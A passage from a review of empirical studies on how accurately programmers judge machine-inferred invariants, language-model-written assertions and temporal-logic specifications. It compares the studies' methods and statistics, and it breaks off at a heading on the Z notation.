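Participants misclassified between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect invariants, depending on the study and class. For correct invariants, Staats and colleagues report a range of 9.1% to 31.7% in their abstract, but their introduction puts the upper end at 39.8%. Their detailed results support the abstract, since the lowest average accuracy on correct invariants is 68.3%, which is an error rate of 31.7%.

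The misclassification rates probably count blank answers as errors. Staats and colleagues write that their statistics use only firm answers, but the individual scores fit a calculation over all invariants. For example, the lowest and highest scores on the 55 correct StackAr invariants at KNU are 45.4% and 96.3%, which are 25 and 53 out of 55. If blanks do count as errors, the rate of false acceptance is somewhat lower than the misclassification rate. The difference is probably modest, because the median share of blanks was between 0% and 13.7%, depending on the group and the kind of invariant.

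In both studies, participants judged correct invariants significantly more accurately than incorrect ones. Staats and colleagues expected this, because they thought people would accept an invariant unless they found a counterexample. They did not expect people to reject so many correct invariants. A bias toward accepting invariants cannot explain those rejections, so participants must often have misread either the invariant or the code.

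In five of the six groups, a person who marked every invariant as correct would have scored higher than the average participant. That person would also have kept every false invariant, so raw accuracy is a poor measure of whether reviewing helps. The StackAr group at KNU was one of the worst cases. The average participant recognised 41 of the 55 correct invariants and missed about 18 of the 30 incorrect ones. If the participant approved all 18, reviewing raised the share of correct invariants in the list from 65% to 70% and removed 14 useful checks.

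Participants had only about 25 seconds per invariant at KNU and between 28 and 42 seconds at KAIST. The KAIST students did better in most comparisons, but they also had more education and a longer lecture, so the studies cannot show how much the extra time helped.

### What predicted success and what did not

Staats and colleagues expected people to do better on smaller, simpler classes, but their test at KNU found no significant difference between any two classes. The difference closest to significance was on incorrect invariants, where participants did better on Matrix than on StackAr, even though StackAr is less than a third the size of Matrix.

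They then looked for correlations between success and each invariant's length, operators, and number of variables and functions. They also tested each participant's grades, years of programming experience and self-rated understanding of invariants. No correlation was above 0.3, and none was consistent across studies and classes. Combining the factors in regression models did not predict success any better. Each study had only three to seven participants per class, so these tests could have missed a moderate effect of skill or experience. The results still suggest that a person's confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Kaufman and Murali studied this question with model-written assertions.

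In most groups, the people who correctly classified the hardest invariants were also the best overall, so difficulty was not random. But few invariants were misclassified by everyone in a group (at most six), and most were of intermediate difficulty. A tool therefore could not solve the problem by leaving out one difficult kind of invariant.

The researchers also examined the incorrect invariants that more than 80% of participants had misclassified, and found that most fail only in unusual situations. For example, StackAr's `top` method returns the most recently added item, or `null` if the stack is empty. Daikon inferred that the result is `null` exactly when the stack is empty. This is false because a program can add `null` to the stack, and `top` will then return it.

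Another example comes from the method that creates a matrix, which stores the array it receives. Daikon inferred that the stored and received arrays have equal elements. Creating a matrix from `null` violates this invariant, even though the two arrays are the same, because Daikon's comparison function returns false when both are `null`. Participants had the function's definition, but they had to read it closely to notice this.

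Both invariants resemble the model-written assertion for `has_close_elements` that fails on [1.0, 1.0]. In each case, the reader forms a sensible idea of what the condition means, and the condition matches that idea on every ordinary input.

### Why the two studies disagree

Nimmer and Ernst found that people removed false invariants easily, but Staats and colleagues found that people missed between a quarter and more than half of them. The most obvious difference is that Nimmer and Ernst's participants had a checker, ESC/Java, which flagged the annotations it could not verify, so they had to judge only those. Participants in the studies by Staats and colleagues had to find the suspicious invariants themselves, without a checker or a computer to run the code.

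The tasks also differed. Nimmer and Ernst's participants had to eliminate ESC/Java's warnings and could delete any annotation they didn't understand. They could delete a true annotation without penalty if the proof did not need it, whereas Staats and colleagues counted every such deletion as a mistake.

The measures differed in a similar way. Nimmer and Ernst's 98% is the share of correct annotations among those remaining at the end. Participants who completed the task score 100% by definition, because ESC/Java accepted every annotation they kept. The figure therefore describes the person and the checker together. The claim that removing annotations was easy comes from interviews, not from counting correct decisions.

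Deleting the preconditions probably made the Korean task harder too, because an invariant's correctness depends on which inputs the method has to handle. Nimmer and Ernst print an annotated version of StackAr in which a method that removes the top item returns `null` exactly when the stack was empty. Staats and colleagues count almost the same condition as false. Nimmer and Ernst's condition is correct because another annotation requires every item on the stack to be non-null.

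A participant who approved the condition in the Korean study may have assumed that nobody would put `null` on a stack. Under the study's instructions, approving it was a mistake, because the code allows `null`. But a programmer checking the condition against their own intent could reasonably approve it. Some of the errors that Staats and colleagues counted may therefore be disagreements about which inputs matter.

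The two results are compatible. A checker or a large number of random tests can do much to establish whether an invariant is true of the code, and people judge this poorly without such help. Neither study measured whether people can recognize an invariant that is true of the code but contrary to what they want the code to do. Staats and colleagues told participants to assume the code was right, and Nimmer and Ernst asked them only to satisfy the checker.

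### Invariants from larger projects

The classes in both studies were small and came from textbooks or mathematical libraries. Hellendoorn and colleagues studied Daikon's output for larger programs. They picked 35 methods from seven C# projects on GitHub and ran each project's own tests, from which Daikon inferred 499 preconditions and postconditions. Four raters with at least five years of software development experience sorted these conditions, with two assigned to each method. The raters could consult the documentation, related code and calls to the method.

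The raters judged 31.7% of the conditions valid, 42.6% invalid, and the other 25.7% irrelevant because they did not involve anything the method uses. They judged 26.5% of preconditions valid, compared with 35.7% of postconditions. They also considered about 17% of the valid conditions useless, mostly because these stated that a value had not changed when the method could not have changed it.

These results are much worse than the 65% to 83% correct in the Korean studies, partly because those studies left out preconditions and used small, self-contained classes. Tests for a large project tend to call each method in only a few ways. In one project, for example, Daikon inferred that a list of permitted names could contain only "Name" and "ToString".

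Nobody checked the raters' judgements against a known answer, so the judgements don't show how accurate the raters were. The two raters disagreed on only about 25 conditions, mostly over what counts as irrelevant, and settled all but four, which they dropped. Their agreement shows that they applied the same standard, but both could have overlooked the same unusual input. They called a condition invalid only if they had convincing evidence against it, so Hellendoorn and colleagues expect the share of conditions rated valid to be slightly too high.

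The raters did find flaws that the tests had missed. Hellendoorn and colleagues built a simpler tool that inferred conditions from random subsets of the tests and labelled a condition valid if it held in all of them. Of the conditions that this tool could express and the raters called invalid, the tool had labelled nearly 30% valid. One stated that a certain variable is never `null`, as a precondition of a method whose first line checks whether it is.

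## An experiment on assertions written by a language model

Daikon fills in fixed templates, but a language model can write any condition that the programming language allows. Kaufman and Murali tested how well 86 Python programmers judged such conditions. In a follow-up, ten more people reasoned aloud. As in the Korean studies, participants had no checker and had to assume that the code was right.

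### Materials and participants

The assertions came from the HumanEval postconditions that Endres and colleagues generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Kaufman and Murali looked for functions that had at least one correct and one incorrect postcondition. They left out postconditions that were trivial, very long or wrong only in their syntax, and dropped three functions with ambiguous implementations. This left 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. Three of the researchers independently reviewed every pair.

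The researchers called an assertion incorrect if it raises an error for at least one result that the function's description allows, so every incorrect assertion was over-restrictive. Because weak assertions counted as correct, the experiment cannot show how often people would approve a vacuous one.

Participants filled in an online survey that took 45 to 60 minutes. Each item showed a function, its description and an assertion, and most items also had a comment explaining the assertion. Participants judged whether the assertion accurately described what the function does, then rated how completely it did so. They also rated their confidence in both answers from 0 to 5.

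The researchers recruited through mailing lists and Slack channels at three large American universities and through contacts at software companies. Two thirds of the participants were professional developers, and most had between one and ten years of programming experience. The researchers received 106 submissions and excluded people who failed any of three attention checks. They report that each person judged 10 items, which would give 860 answers, but they count only 737. They removed 18 answers given in under 20 seconds, which left 719, or about 14 for each of the 52 assertions.

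### Accuracy, confidence and time

Participants correctly classified 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The table shows the average time for each kind of answer.

| Assertion | Answer | Share of answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | approved | 73.9% | 103.4 s |
| Correct | rejected (false rejection) | 26.1% | 108.4 s |
| Incorrect | rejected | 49.0% | 123.0 s |
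| Incorrect | approved (false acceptance) | 51.0% | 97.1 s |

Participants approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so an approval was only weak evidence that an assertion was correct. The odds of a right answer were about 2.8 to 1 for correct assertions and slightly below 1 to 1 for incorrect ones. The ratio of these odds is the 2.94 that Kaufman and Murali report.

Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 in all four rows of the table. People who approved a flawed assertion were about as sure as people who caught the flaw. Reviewers therefore cannot find their mistakes by rechecking the answers they felt unsure about.

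False acceptances were the quickest answers and correct rejections the slowest. This doesn't show that people would catch more errors if they took more time, because someone who already suspects a flaw may spend extra time confirming it. The programmers here took more than twice as long per item as the Korean participants but recognised a smaller share of incorrect conditions than most of the Korean groups. However, the materials differ too much for a close comparison.

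Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. Staats and colleagues had also found no effect of experience, in a study with fewer people. Neither study included many programmers with decades of practice or any specialists in formal verification.

The researchers designed the experiment to test the effect of comments and registered their hypotheses about comments in advance. They noticed the gap between correct and incorrect assertions during early analysis and then looked for explanations. An unplanned finding is usually weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction, but this gap is large, and Staats and colleagues had predicted and found the same one in 2012. The later results about which features make an assertion hard to judge are more tentative, because the researchers ran many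 tests without correcting for their number.

### An assertion that nine in ten people misjudged

The largest gap was for a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the values they share, sorted and without repeats. The two assertions that participants saw are equivalent to these, where `first` and `second` are the lists and `result` is what the function returned:

```
# correct
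assert all(x in first and x in second for x in result) and \
    result == sorted(set(result))

# incorrect
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
    if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

In the experiment, 92.3% of those who saw the correct assertion recognised it as correct, and only 10.0% of those who saw the incorrect one recognised it as incorrect.

The incorrect assertion builds its own expected result and compares it with the actual result. It goes through the first list, keeps each value that is also in the second list and occurs exactly once in the result, and sorts the values it kept. The count doesn't remove repeats, though it seems to, because it counts occurrences in the result and not in the first list. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. Both copies of 1 in the first list meet the conditions, so the assertion builds [1, 1] and raises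 an error because this differs from [1].

The description includes two examples, which appear in the first two rows of this table.

| First list | Second list | Result | Is it right? | Correct assertion | Incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 4, 34, 653, 2, 5] | [5, 7, 1, 5, 653, 121] | [1, 5, 653] | yes | accepts | accepts |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [2, 3] | yes | accepts | accepts |
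| [1, 1, 2] | [1, 4] | [1] | yes | accepts | rejects |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [3, 2] | no | rejects | rejects |
| [5, 3, 2, 8] | [3, 2] | [ ] | no | accepts | accepts |

The two assertions disagree only when a value in the result occurs more than once in the first list. Neither example includes such a value, so a participant who worked through both would have found no problem. The first example does contain a repeated number, but it is in the second list.

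As the last row shows, neither assertion requires the result to contain all the shared values, so a function that always returned an empty list would pass both. Lahiri found the same omission in GPT-4's Dafny specification for this problem.

The percentages for single functions rest on few answers. A rate of 10.0% could come from one right answer out of ten, in which case the true rate could plausibly be above 40%. The researchers also picked `common` because it had the largest gap among 26 functions, and the largest of many noisy differences usually overstates the true difference.

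### A function where the pattern reversed

The function `match_parens` takes two strings of parentheses and checks whether joining them in at least one order gives a balanced string. For this function, 82.4% of participants recognised the incorrect assertion, but only 18.2% recognised the correct one, which never raises a false error. A general tendency to approve assertions cannot explain why most participants rejected a correct one.

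Kaufman and Murali do not explain the reversal or print the two assertions. The correct assertion may have been incomplete, and participants may have called it wrong for that reason.

A remark from the follow-up study shows how this could happen. The function `any_int` takes three numbers and returns True if all of them are integers and one is the sum of the other two. A participant who saw the incorrect assertion for this function objected that "we are missing the requirement that they are all integers". That was a good reason to reject the assertion if it said that the function returns True exactly when one number is the sum of the others. It would then raise an error for 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0, where the function returns False. But an assertion can also leave out a requirement and still be correct, as the correct one for `common` does. Someone who rejects every assertion with a missing requirement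 will catch those that are wrong because of it, but will also reject many that are correct but weak.

If this happened often, some of the 26% of false rejections were sensible objections to weak assertions. The data don't show how often it happened, because the researchers recorded whether people rejected an assertion but not why.

### What comments changed

Language models usually explain the assertions they write, and the researchers expected these explanations to help. They prepared five versions of each assertion, one without a comment and four with comments that GPT-3.5 had written and a person had sorted by how well they matched the assertion. The table describes the versions, using the correct assertion for `common` as the example. The times are estimates from a statistical model.

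| Comment | Relation to the assertion | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 94.3 s |
| Exact | says the same thing | values are in both lists, sorted, without repeats | 114.5 s |
| Over-specified | is stricter | also says that each value occurs only once in each list | 109.6 s |
| Under-specified | is less strict | leaves out that there are no repeats | 111.8 s |
| Incorrect | adds one condition and omits another | says that all shared values are present, but nothing about order or repeats | 105.3 s |

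Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. People spent about 20 seconds longer on an item with an exact comment than on one without a comment, probably because they compared the comment with the assertion.

This null result rules out that comments make people reliable judges, but the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, such as five percentage points. The 719 answers were spread over five versions, about 144 each, so two versions would have to differ by roughly 11 points for the difference to stand out from chance.

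Under-specified comments seemed to make participants less accurate. They judged 54.3% of items with these comments correctly, compared with 62.7% of items without a comment, but that difference could be due to chance. They did significantly worse than with exact comments (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.037). If the two kinds of comment had the same effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 4% of the time. The result would not remain significant after correcting for the three possible comparisons with exact comments. It is also odd that the researchers report a significant loss of accuracy only for under-specified comments, since the incorrect comments also omit a condition and add a wrong one.

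An omission in a comment could plausibly mislead readers when the assertion is over-restrictive. Such an assertion contains a condition that should not be there, so a comment that omits the condition describes the correct assertion. For `common`, an accurate comment on the correct assertion counts in the study as an under-specified comment on the incorrect one. A reader who compares that comment with the function will find that they match and may approve the assertion without reading it closely. If this were the main cause, the loss should appear mostly with incorrect assertions. However, Kaufman and Murali report no sign that the effect of comments depended on whether the assertion was correct.

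The evidence on confidence is stronger. Participants were more confident with an under-specified comment than with no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99 out of 5, p = 0.005). The increase was small, but accuracy did not increase with it.

Earlier work on comments in ordinary code found something similar. *Commenting source code* (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2021) summarises an experiment in which 277 programmers fixed and extended short programs, and the kind of comment had no significant influence on whether their answers were correct. But in an experiment with 173 programmers, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) found that comments significantly influenced how much of a model's suggested code people adopted, whatever their expertise. It measured adoption by comparing the code people submitted with the code the model had suggested.

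### How people reasoned about the assertions

To find out why people succeeded or failed, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions for five functions. They chose the three functions with the largest gaps in the main experiment (`common`, `match_parens` and `has_close_elements`) and two with almost no gap (`any_int` and `choose_num`). Each person saw three incorrect and two correct assertions, always with an exact comment.

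In 31 of the 50 cases, participants began with the description or comment and then read the code to confirm what they expected. The researchers identified five strategies that people used to reach a verdict, often several at once:

- **Comparing clauses:** matching each part of the assertion with a part of the function or its description.
- **Walking through the logic:** following the data through the assertion step by step.
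- **Positive examples:** finding an input and output that the assertion accepts.
- **Negative examples:** finding an input and output for which the assertion fails.
- **Intuition:** deciding that it looks right or wrong without a systematic check.

Comparing clauses worked well for some assertions. In the main experiment, participants had judged five of the ten assertions for these functions with at least 75% accuracy. For four of those five, every person in the follow-up compared clauses at least once. This strategy can detect a missing requirement, as with `any_int`, but it works poorly on the incorrect assertion for `common`. Every word of that function's description has a counterpart in the assertion (`sorted` for "sorted", membership in both lists for "common", and a count of one for "unique"), and the error is in how these parts interact.

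Only a negative example proves that an assertion is over-restrictive, and participants used one in 18 of the 29 cases in which they called an assertion incorrect. In 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected a flaw and used the example to confirm it. So participants mostly did not find flaws by searching for counterexamples, and they often did not look for one unless something had made them suspicious. This fits the main experiment, in which false acceptances were quick.

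Participants relied at least partly on intuition in 12 cases and were wrong in 7 of them, compared with 4 of the other 38. Intuition may have caused some of these errors, but participants may also have turned to it when an assertion was too hard to work through. One participant said, "maybe I'm missing some subtle detail, but it sounds correct".

In the main experiment, accuracy also varied with the form of the assertion. Participants' odds of judging an assertion correctly were about twice as high if it contained a type check or set part of the result equal to a formula. They did somewhat worse on "if–then" conditions, such as the one for `has_close_elements`, and on conditions about single elements of a list, though both differences were borderline. Type checks are much less valuable than equalities, however, because they reject few mutants and equalities reject most. Incorrect assertions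 had slightly more branches by one measure, but this did not explain why people misjudged them.

The ten people in the follow-up did much better than the 86 in the main experiment. They made 11 mistakes in 50 judgements, so they were right 78% of the time. People in the main experiment would have been right about 56% of the time on the same assertions in the same proportions. The reported counts also imply that the gap disappeared. Participants called 29 assertions incorrect when 30 were, so their 11 mistakes were 6 false acceptances among 30 incorrect assertions and 5 false rejections among 20 correct ones.

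Kaufman and Murali do not discuss this difference, and ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion. The ten may have been better at the task, since nine had more than five years of experience, though experience made no difference among the 86. Having to explain a verdict to a researcher may also make people check it more carefully. If so, the 51% false acceptance rate partly reflects how much effort people put into an online survey, and a working programmer with a deadline could do better or worse.

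### Two explanations for the gap

Kaufman and Murali suggest that people may be biased toward accepting specifications written by AI, or that recognising an error may take more mental effort than confirming that a statement is right.

For the first explanation, they cite *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* (Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun, 2024), in which 40 computer science students tried to fix real bugs in Java projects. For some bugs, students received a deceptive suggestion, a change that made all the project's tests pass but did not properly fix the bug. Of the 40 fixes attempted with a deceptive suggestion, 27 passed the tests but were still wrong, compared with 6 of the 40 attempted without any suggestion. The researchers had warned the students that passing the tests does not mean the bug is fixed.

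This shows that people adopt plausible suggestions, but it is not evidence about AI in particular, because Eladawy and colleagues did not tell the students whether a person or a program had written a suggestion. Kaufman and Murali did not vary who appeared to have written the assertions either, so their experiment cannot separate trust in AI from a general readiness to approve.

Experiments that vary the label have found little evidence of a bias in favour of AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review four pieces of code, with a note saying whether the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code or its author. Some participants may have overlooked the note, and the engineers rated the code instead of judging whether it was correct. Earlier studies that Butler and colleagues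 review found that AI labels lowered ratings or made people reject patches more often.

In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 158 of 225 developers said they find AI-written changes harder to approve than changes written by people. Of those 158, 46 said one reason was that the code can look right and be wrong. Developers' reported caution may differ from their behavior. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), whose title summarizes its result, tracked the eye movements of 32 people as they reviewed code with or without a label saying that a model had written it.

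The second explanation fits more of the evidence. It matches the expectation of Staats and colleagues that people accept a condition unless they find a counterexample. A reader who tries a few ordinary cases and stops can approve many flawed assertions without trusting the machine that wrote them. The incorrect assertion for `common` is an example. So are the invariants that most Korean participants misjudged, which came from Daikon, a tool that predates language models.

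An unfinished search cannot explain the false rejections. As in the Korean studies, some probably come from misreading the assertion or the code, and others may come from objecting that something is missing. The 49% and 74% are averages over these mistakes, and the mix varies from function to function.

### Judging how much an assertion leaves out

The completeness ratings are the only evidence from this experiment on whether people notice weak assertions. For the correct assertions, Kaufman and Murali found a rank correlation of 0.18 between these ratings and the mutant scores that Endres and colleagues had computed, where 0 means the two rankings are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. On average, participants rated correct assertions 2.66 for completeness and incorrect ones 2.35.

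The researchers conclude from this that developers have an intuitive understanding of completeness. The correlation is statistically significant but weak. Squaring it shows that one ranking accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the other. Noise may be part of the reason, because each rating is one person's opinion and the mutant scores are imperfect. The average of many people's ratings might follow the scores more closely, but a programmer who reviews a specification alone has only one opinion, and a single rating is a weak guide to how many bugs the assertion would catch. The higher rating for correct assertions is also hard to interpret, because people who thought an assertion was wrong may have lowered its completeness rating for that reason.

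### Which errors would reach a reviewer

Participants saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect assertions, all written by models released in 2023 or earlier. The Dafny results of Faria and colleagues suggest that newer models make fewer mistakes on short functions, so a reviewer would see flawed specifications less often. Kaufman and Murali argue that their findings should carry over to newer models because they studied human understanding and not the models. Their argument is reasonable for flaws of the same kind, but if newer models make different mistakes, people may find them easier or harder to see.

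A tool can also remove many flawed assertions before anyone reads them. *DeCon* (2025) describes a simple filter that runs each postcondition on the examples in the function's description. Among HumanEval postconditions that failed the benchmark's own tests, the filter caught 80% of those written by GPT-3.5 (539 of 671) and 71% of those written by GPT-4 (194 of 275). It misses errors that the examples do not reveal, like the one in `common`. A reviewer using such a filter would see far fewer incorrect assertions, but those left would tend to be the ones that people in this experiment found hardest to catch.

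## Experiments on temporal logic and other specification languages

The conditions in the last two sections mostly describe a single function call. Many systems keep running, and their specifications concern the order and timing of events, for example that a lift never moves while its doors are open. Engineers often write such conditions in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to "and", "or" and "not". Experiments with readers of temporal logic also help fill a gap in the evidence on assertions, because they include weak specifications, whereas all the incorrect assertions that Kaufman and Murali used were over-restrictive.

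### Two temporal logics

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of states. G means "in every state from now on", F means "now or in some later state", and X means "in the next state". U stands for "until": `x U y` requires y to hold at some point and x to hold in every state before that. Here is an LTL formula about a red light:

```
G(Red -> (X(not Red) and X(X(Red))))
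```

The arrow means "if … then", so every time the red light is on, it must go off one state later and come back on one state after that. This sounds like a blinking light, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula, because the "if" part never applies.

Signal temporal logic, or STL, works with quantities that change over time, such as a robot's position, and gives each operator a time interval. Let d be a robot's distance from its nearest opponent and g its distance from a goal:

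```
G[0,30](d > 1) and F[0,30](g < 1)
```

The formula requires the robot to be more than one space from the nearest opponent at every step from 0 to 30, and less than one space from the goal at some step from 0 to 30. If the first interval ended at step 20, the robot could run into an opponent at step 25 and still satisfy the formula by reaching the goal at step 28.

### Judging whether a formula guarantees a win

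Researchers who infer temporal-logic formulas from data often describe the formulas as easy for people to interpret. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) checked 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims for supporting evidence. Three cited research on human understanding, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

They then ran their own test with 62 people. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited people from formal methods research groups. Participants learned the notation and the rules of a game of capture the flag on a grid, and answered practice questions with feedback. Each of them then judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. A case consisted of a starting position and an STL formula that constrained how the blue team could move. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring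 it home while avoiding the red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- every plan that satisfies the formula wins
- no plan can satisfy the formula
- some plan that satisfies the formula loses

A formula counted as "valid" only if the first answer was correct for it. A formula that allows a loss is too weak, and one that no plan can satisfy is as restrictive as possible. But a formula that ruled out only some winning plans could still count as valid. The question was therefore close to asking whether the formula was complete, while Kaufman and Murali mainly asked whether an assertion was correct.

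Participants gave the right answer in 13.6 of the 30 cases on average, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Someone who picked answers at random would score about 33%. Half of the 60 formulas were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would score about 50%, more than the average participant. The same was true of most groups in the Korean studies of Daikon's invariants.

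Participants were right significantly more often than wrong on valid formulas, but wrong significantly more often than right on formulas that allowed a loss, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which would produce this pattern. Stopping the search early could also explain why programmers approve assertions that fail only on unusual inputs.

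The researchers presented the formulas in three formats: the raw formula, an English version with one condition per line and indentation for nesting, and a decision tree. Format did not significantly affect accuracy, although participants said they preferred the English. The English version replaced every symbol with words, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the main reason people did badly. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect either, but all the formulas were short (17 to 49 symbols), and accuracy was slightly lower for longer formulas.

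People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation was 0.28, so familiarity accounted for about 8% of the variation in rank. The researchers asked people to rate their own familiarity, then lowered the ratings of those whose explanations showed they had misunderstood the question, such as by counting everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

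The 13 people familiar with formal methods were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. Siu told MIT News (2023) that even people who work on formal methods have little training in this kind of checking.

### Asking people to produce examples

Readers who stop at the first winning plan might do better if the task required them to explore further. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 55 people, again mostly from the general public, using a simpler game. A blue robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a stationary red player. Participants judged whether each of ten formulas was valid, meaning that blue always wins, or invalid, meaning that blue could lose.

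The control group answered the question directly, while participants in the other two groups first had to draw example paths for the robot. They had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a formula to call it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, software rejected paths that did not satisfy the formula. A participant who failed three times in a row could give up and guess, but the researchers counted the guess as wrong.

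The table excludes eight people who the researchers judged had given up on the task, mostly because they answered too quickly. It also excludes four others who thought aloud while taking part.

| Group | People | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% | 20 min |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 min |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 min |

Accuracy averaged 65% overall. Every group did significantly better than chance, but accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. With groups this small and scores this spread out, a difference between two groups would have to be about 11 points to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, doubling the time people spent on the task did not make them reliable.

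Drawing paths may have helped so little because a participant could draw three winning paths correctly and still approve a bad formula. One losing path that satisfies the formula proves it invalid, but three winning paths don't rule out a losing one. The results from the group without feedback fit this explanation. Participants who misjudged an invalid formula were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it than those who judged it correctly. They understood the formula well enough to satisfy it, but did not find the losing path.

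One participant described a better approach, which was to search for a counterexample: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to search this way, or having software show them the edge cases.

Participants in this experiment were not significantly more accurate on valid formulas than on invalid ones, so the results do not confirm the bias toward approval that Siu and colleagues found. Participants' confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group, which is consistent with Siu and colleagues' findings.

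### Why the two accuracy figures are not comparable

It would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that people improved from 45% to 65%. The table shows how the experiments differed.

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Expected score from random answers | 33% | 50% |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Formulas per person | 30 | 10 |
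| Symbols per formula | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| People excluded for giving up | none reported | 8 |

The number of possible answers matters most. Suppose that a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × (chance of a lucky guess)

For the first experiment, 0.45 = k + (1 − k)/3, so k is about 0.18. For the second, 0.65 = k + (1 − k)/2, so k is 0.30. The gap between the experiments shrinks from 20 points to about 12.

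Even this correction is rough, because people do not guess evenly. In the first experiment, they leaned toward "valid". The third answer also meant that participants could recognise that a formula was invalid but be marked wrong for choosing the wrong reason, which was impossible in the second experiment. The remaining gap could come from the simpler game, the more thorough introduction or the exclusion of people who gave up, while longer formulas would be expected to narrow it.

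### How people misread linear temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make with linear temporal logic (LTL). They began the project after two of them attended a talk where neither the speaker nor the audience noticed a mistake in the introduction to LTL. They collected typical errors from 90 students in an applied logic course and used these errors to write questions for three more groups: 57 students from the next year's course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who reasoned aloud.

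Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The table shows the error rates for the two kinds of translation.

| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% wrong | 47% wrong |
| 29 researchers | 15% wrong | 28% wrong |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 24% wrong | 47% wrong |

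People made about twice as many mistakes when they wrote formulas as when they read them. Greenman and colleagues list errors in 82 of 728 answers (11%) to the yes-or-no questions about a single sequence. The difference between writing and reading seems to favour the proposal that a model should write the specification and a person should read it. But a reader's mistakes matter more when nobody else checks the formula, and many of the mistakes were systematic. The table shows four of these systematic mistakes. The third is a formula that people wrote, and the others are formulas that they misread.

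| Formula | What people took it to mean | A run on which the two differ | Does the formula allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Red -> X(X(X(Red)))` | whenever the light is on, it is on three states later | off at first, then one flash | yes |
| `G(Red -> (X(not Red) and X(X(Red))))` | the light blinks forever | the light never comes on | yes |
| `F(Red and X(G(not Red)))` | the light is on in exactly one state | two flashes, then off for good | yes |
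| `Red U Blue` | red stays on until blue comes on, if it ever does | red on forever, blue never | no |

The first formula has no G in front, so it constrains only the first state. The second is the formula from the start of this section. To be correct, the third would also have to keep the light off until its single flash. Four of the researchers' answers contained this kind of mistake, and Greenman and colleagues also found it in a published robotics paper.

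In the first three rows, the formula is weaker than the reader believes, so someone who wants the stricter meaning would approve it by mistake. In the last row, the formula is stricter than the reader believes. Someone might approve `Heating U Stop` for a heater that should stay on until someone presses a stop button, although the formula rejects every run in which nobody presses it. In the translation questions, half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who reasoned aloud made this mistake about "until".

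Greenman and colleagues suspect that the mistake about blinking reflects confirmation bias. They suggest that people might have avoided it if also asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. Hurley and colleagues later asked for examples that satisfy the formula and saw no significant improvement, but they did not ask for one that violates it.

### Why translating a formula is easier than judging it

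Most of Greenman's participants translated formulas correctly, while most of Siu's participants could not tell whether a formula was safe. The results differ partly because Greenman's participants had all studied or used LTL, and partly because the tasks require different kinds of reasoning.

A person can translate a formula into English by replacing each operator with its English name. Greenman and colleagues note that someone could turn `Red U Green` into "Red is on until Green is on" without showing whether they understand it. To check whether one sequence of states satisfies a formula, a person has to know what the operators mean, but has only that sequence to consider.

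To judge what a formula guarantees, a reader has to consider every run it allows. If a robot can stay still or move in four directions at each of 30 steps, there are 5^30 possible paths, or almost a billion trillion. Nobody can check them one by one, so the reader has to argue that no path that satisfies the formula loses the game. That argument depends on the map and the rules of the game as well as the formula.

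In the weak version of the robot formula from earlier, the first interval ends at step 20. A correct translation is "for the first 20 steps the robot stays more than one space from every opponent, and it reaches the goal by step 30". The flaw is that neither the formula nor the translation requires the robot to keep that distance for the next ten steps.

The format comparison by Siu and colleagues supports this explanation, since giving participants an English translation did not improve their accuracy. People with no training in logic also did well when the task was closer to translation. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), such people used a system called ASQ-IT to form and interpret temporal-logic queries about how a simulated car behaved, and the researchers describe their performance as remarkably proficient. Some participants still ignored the part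 of a query that constrained the rest of the car's behaviour.

### Readers of the Z notation

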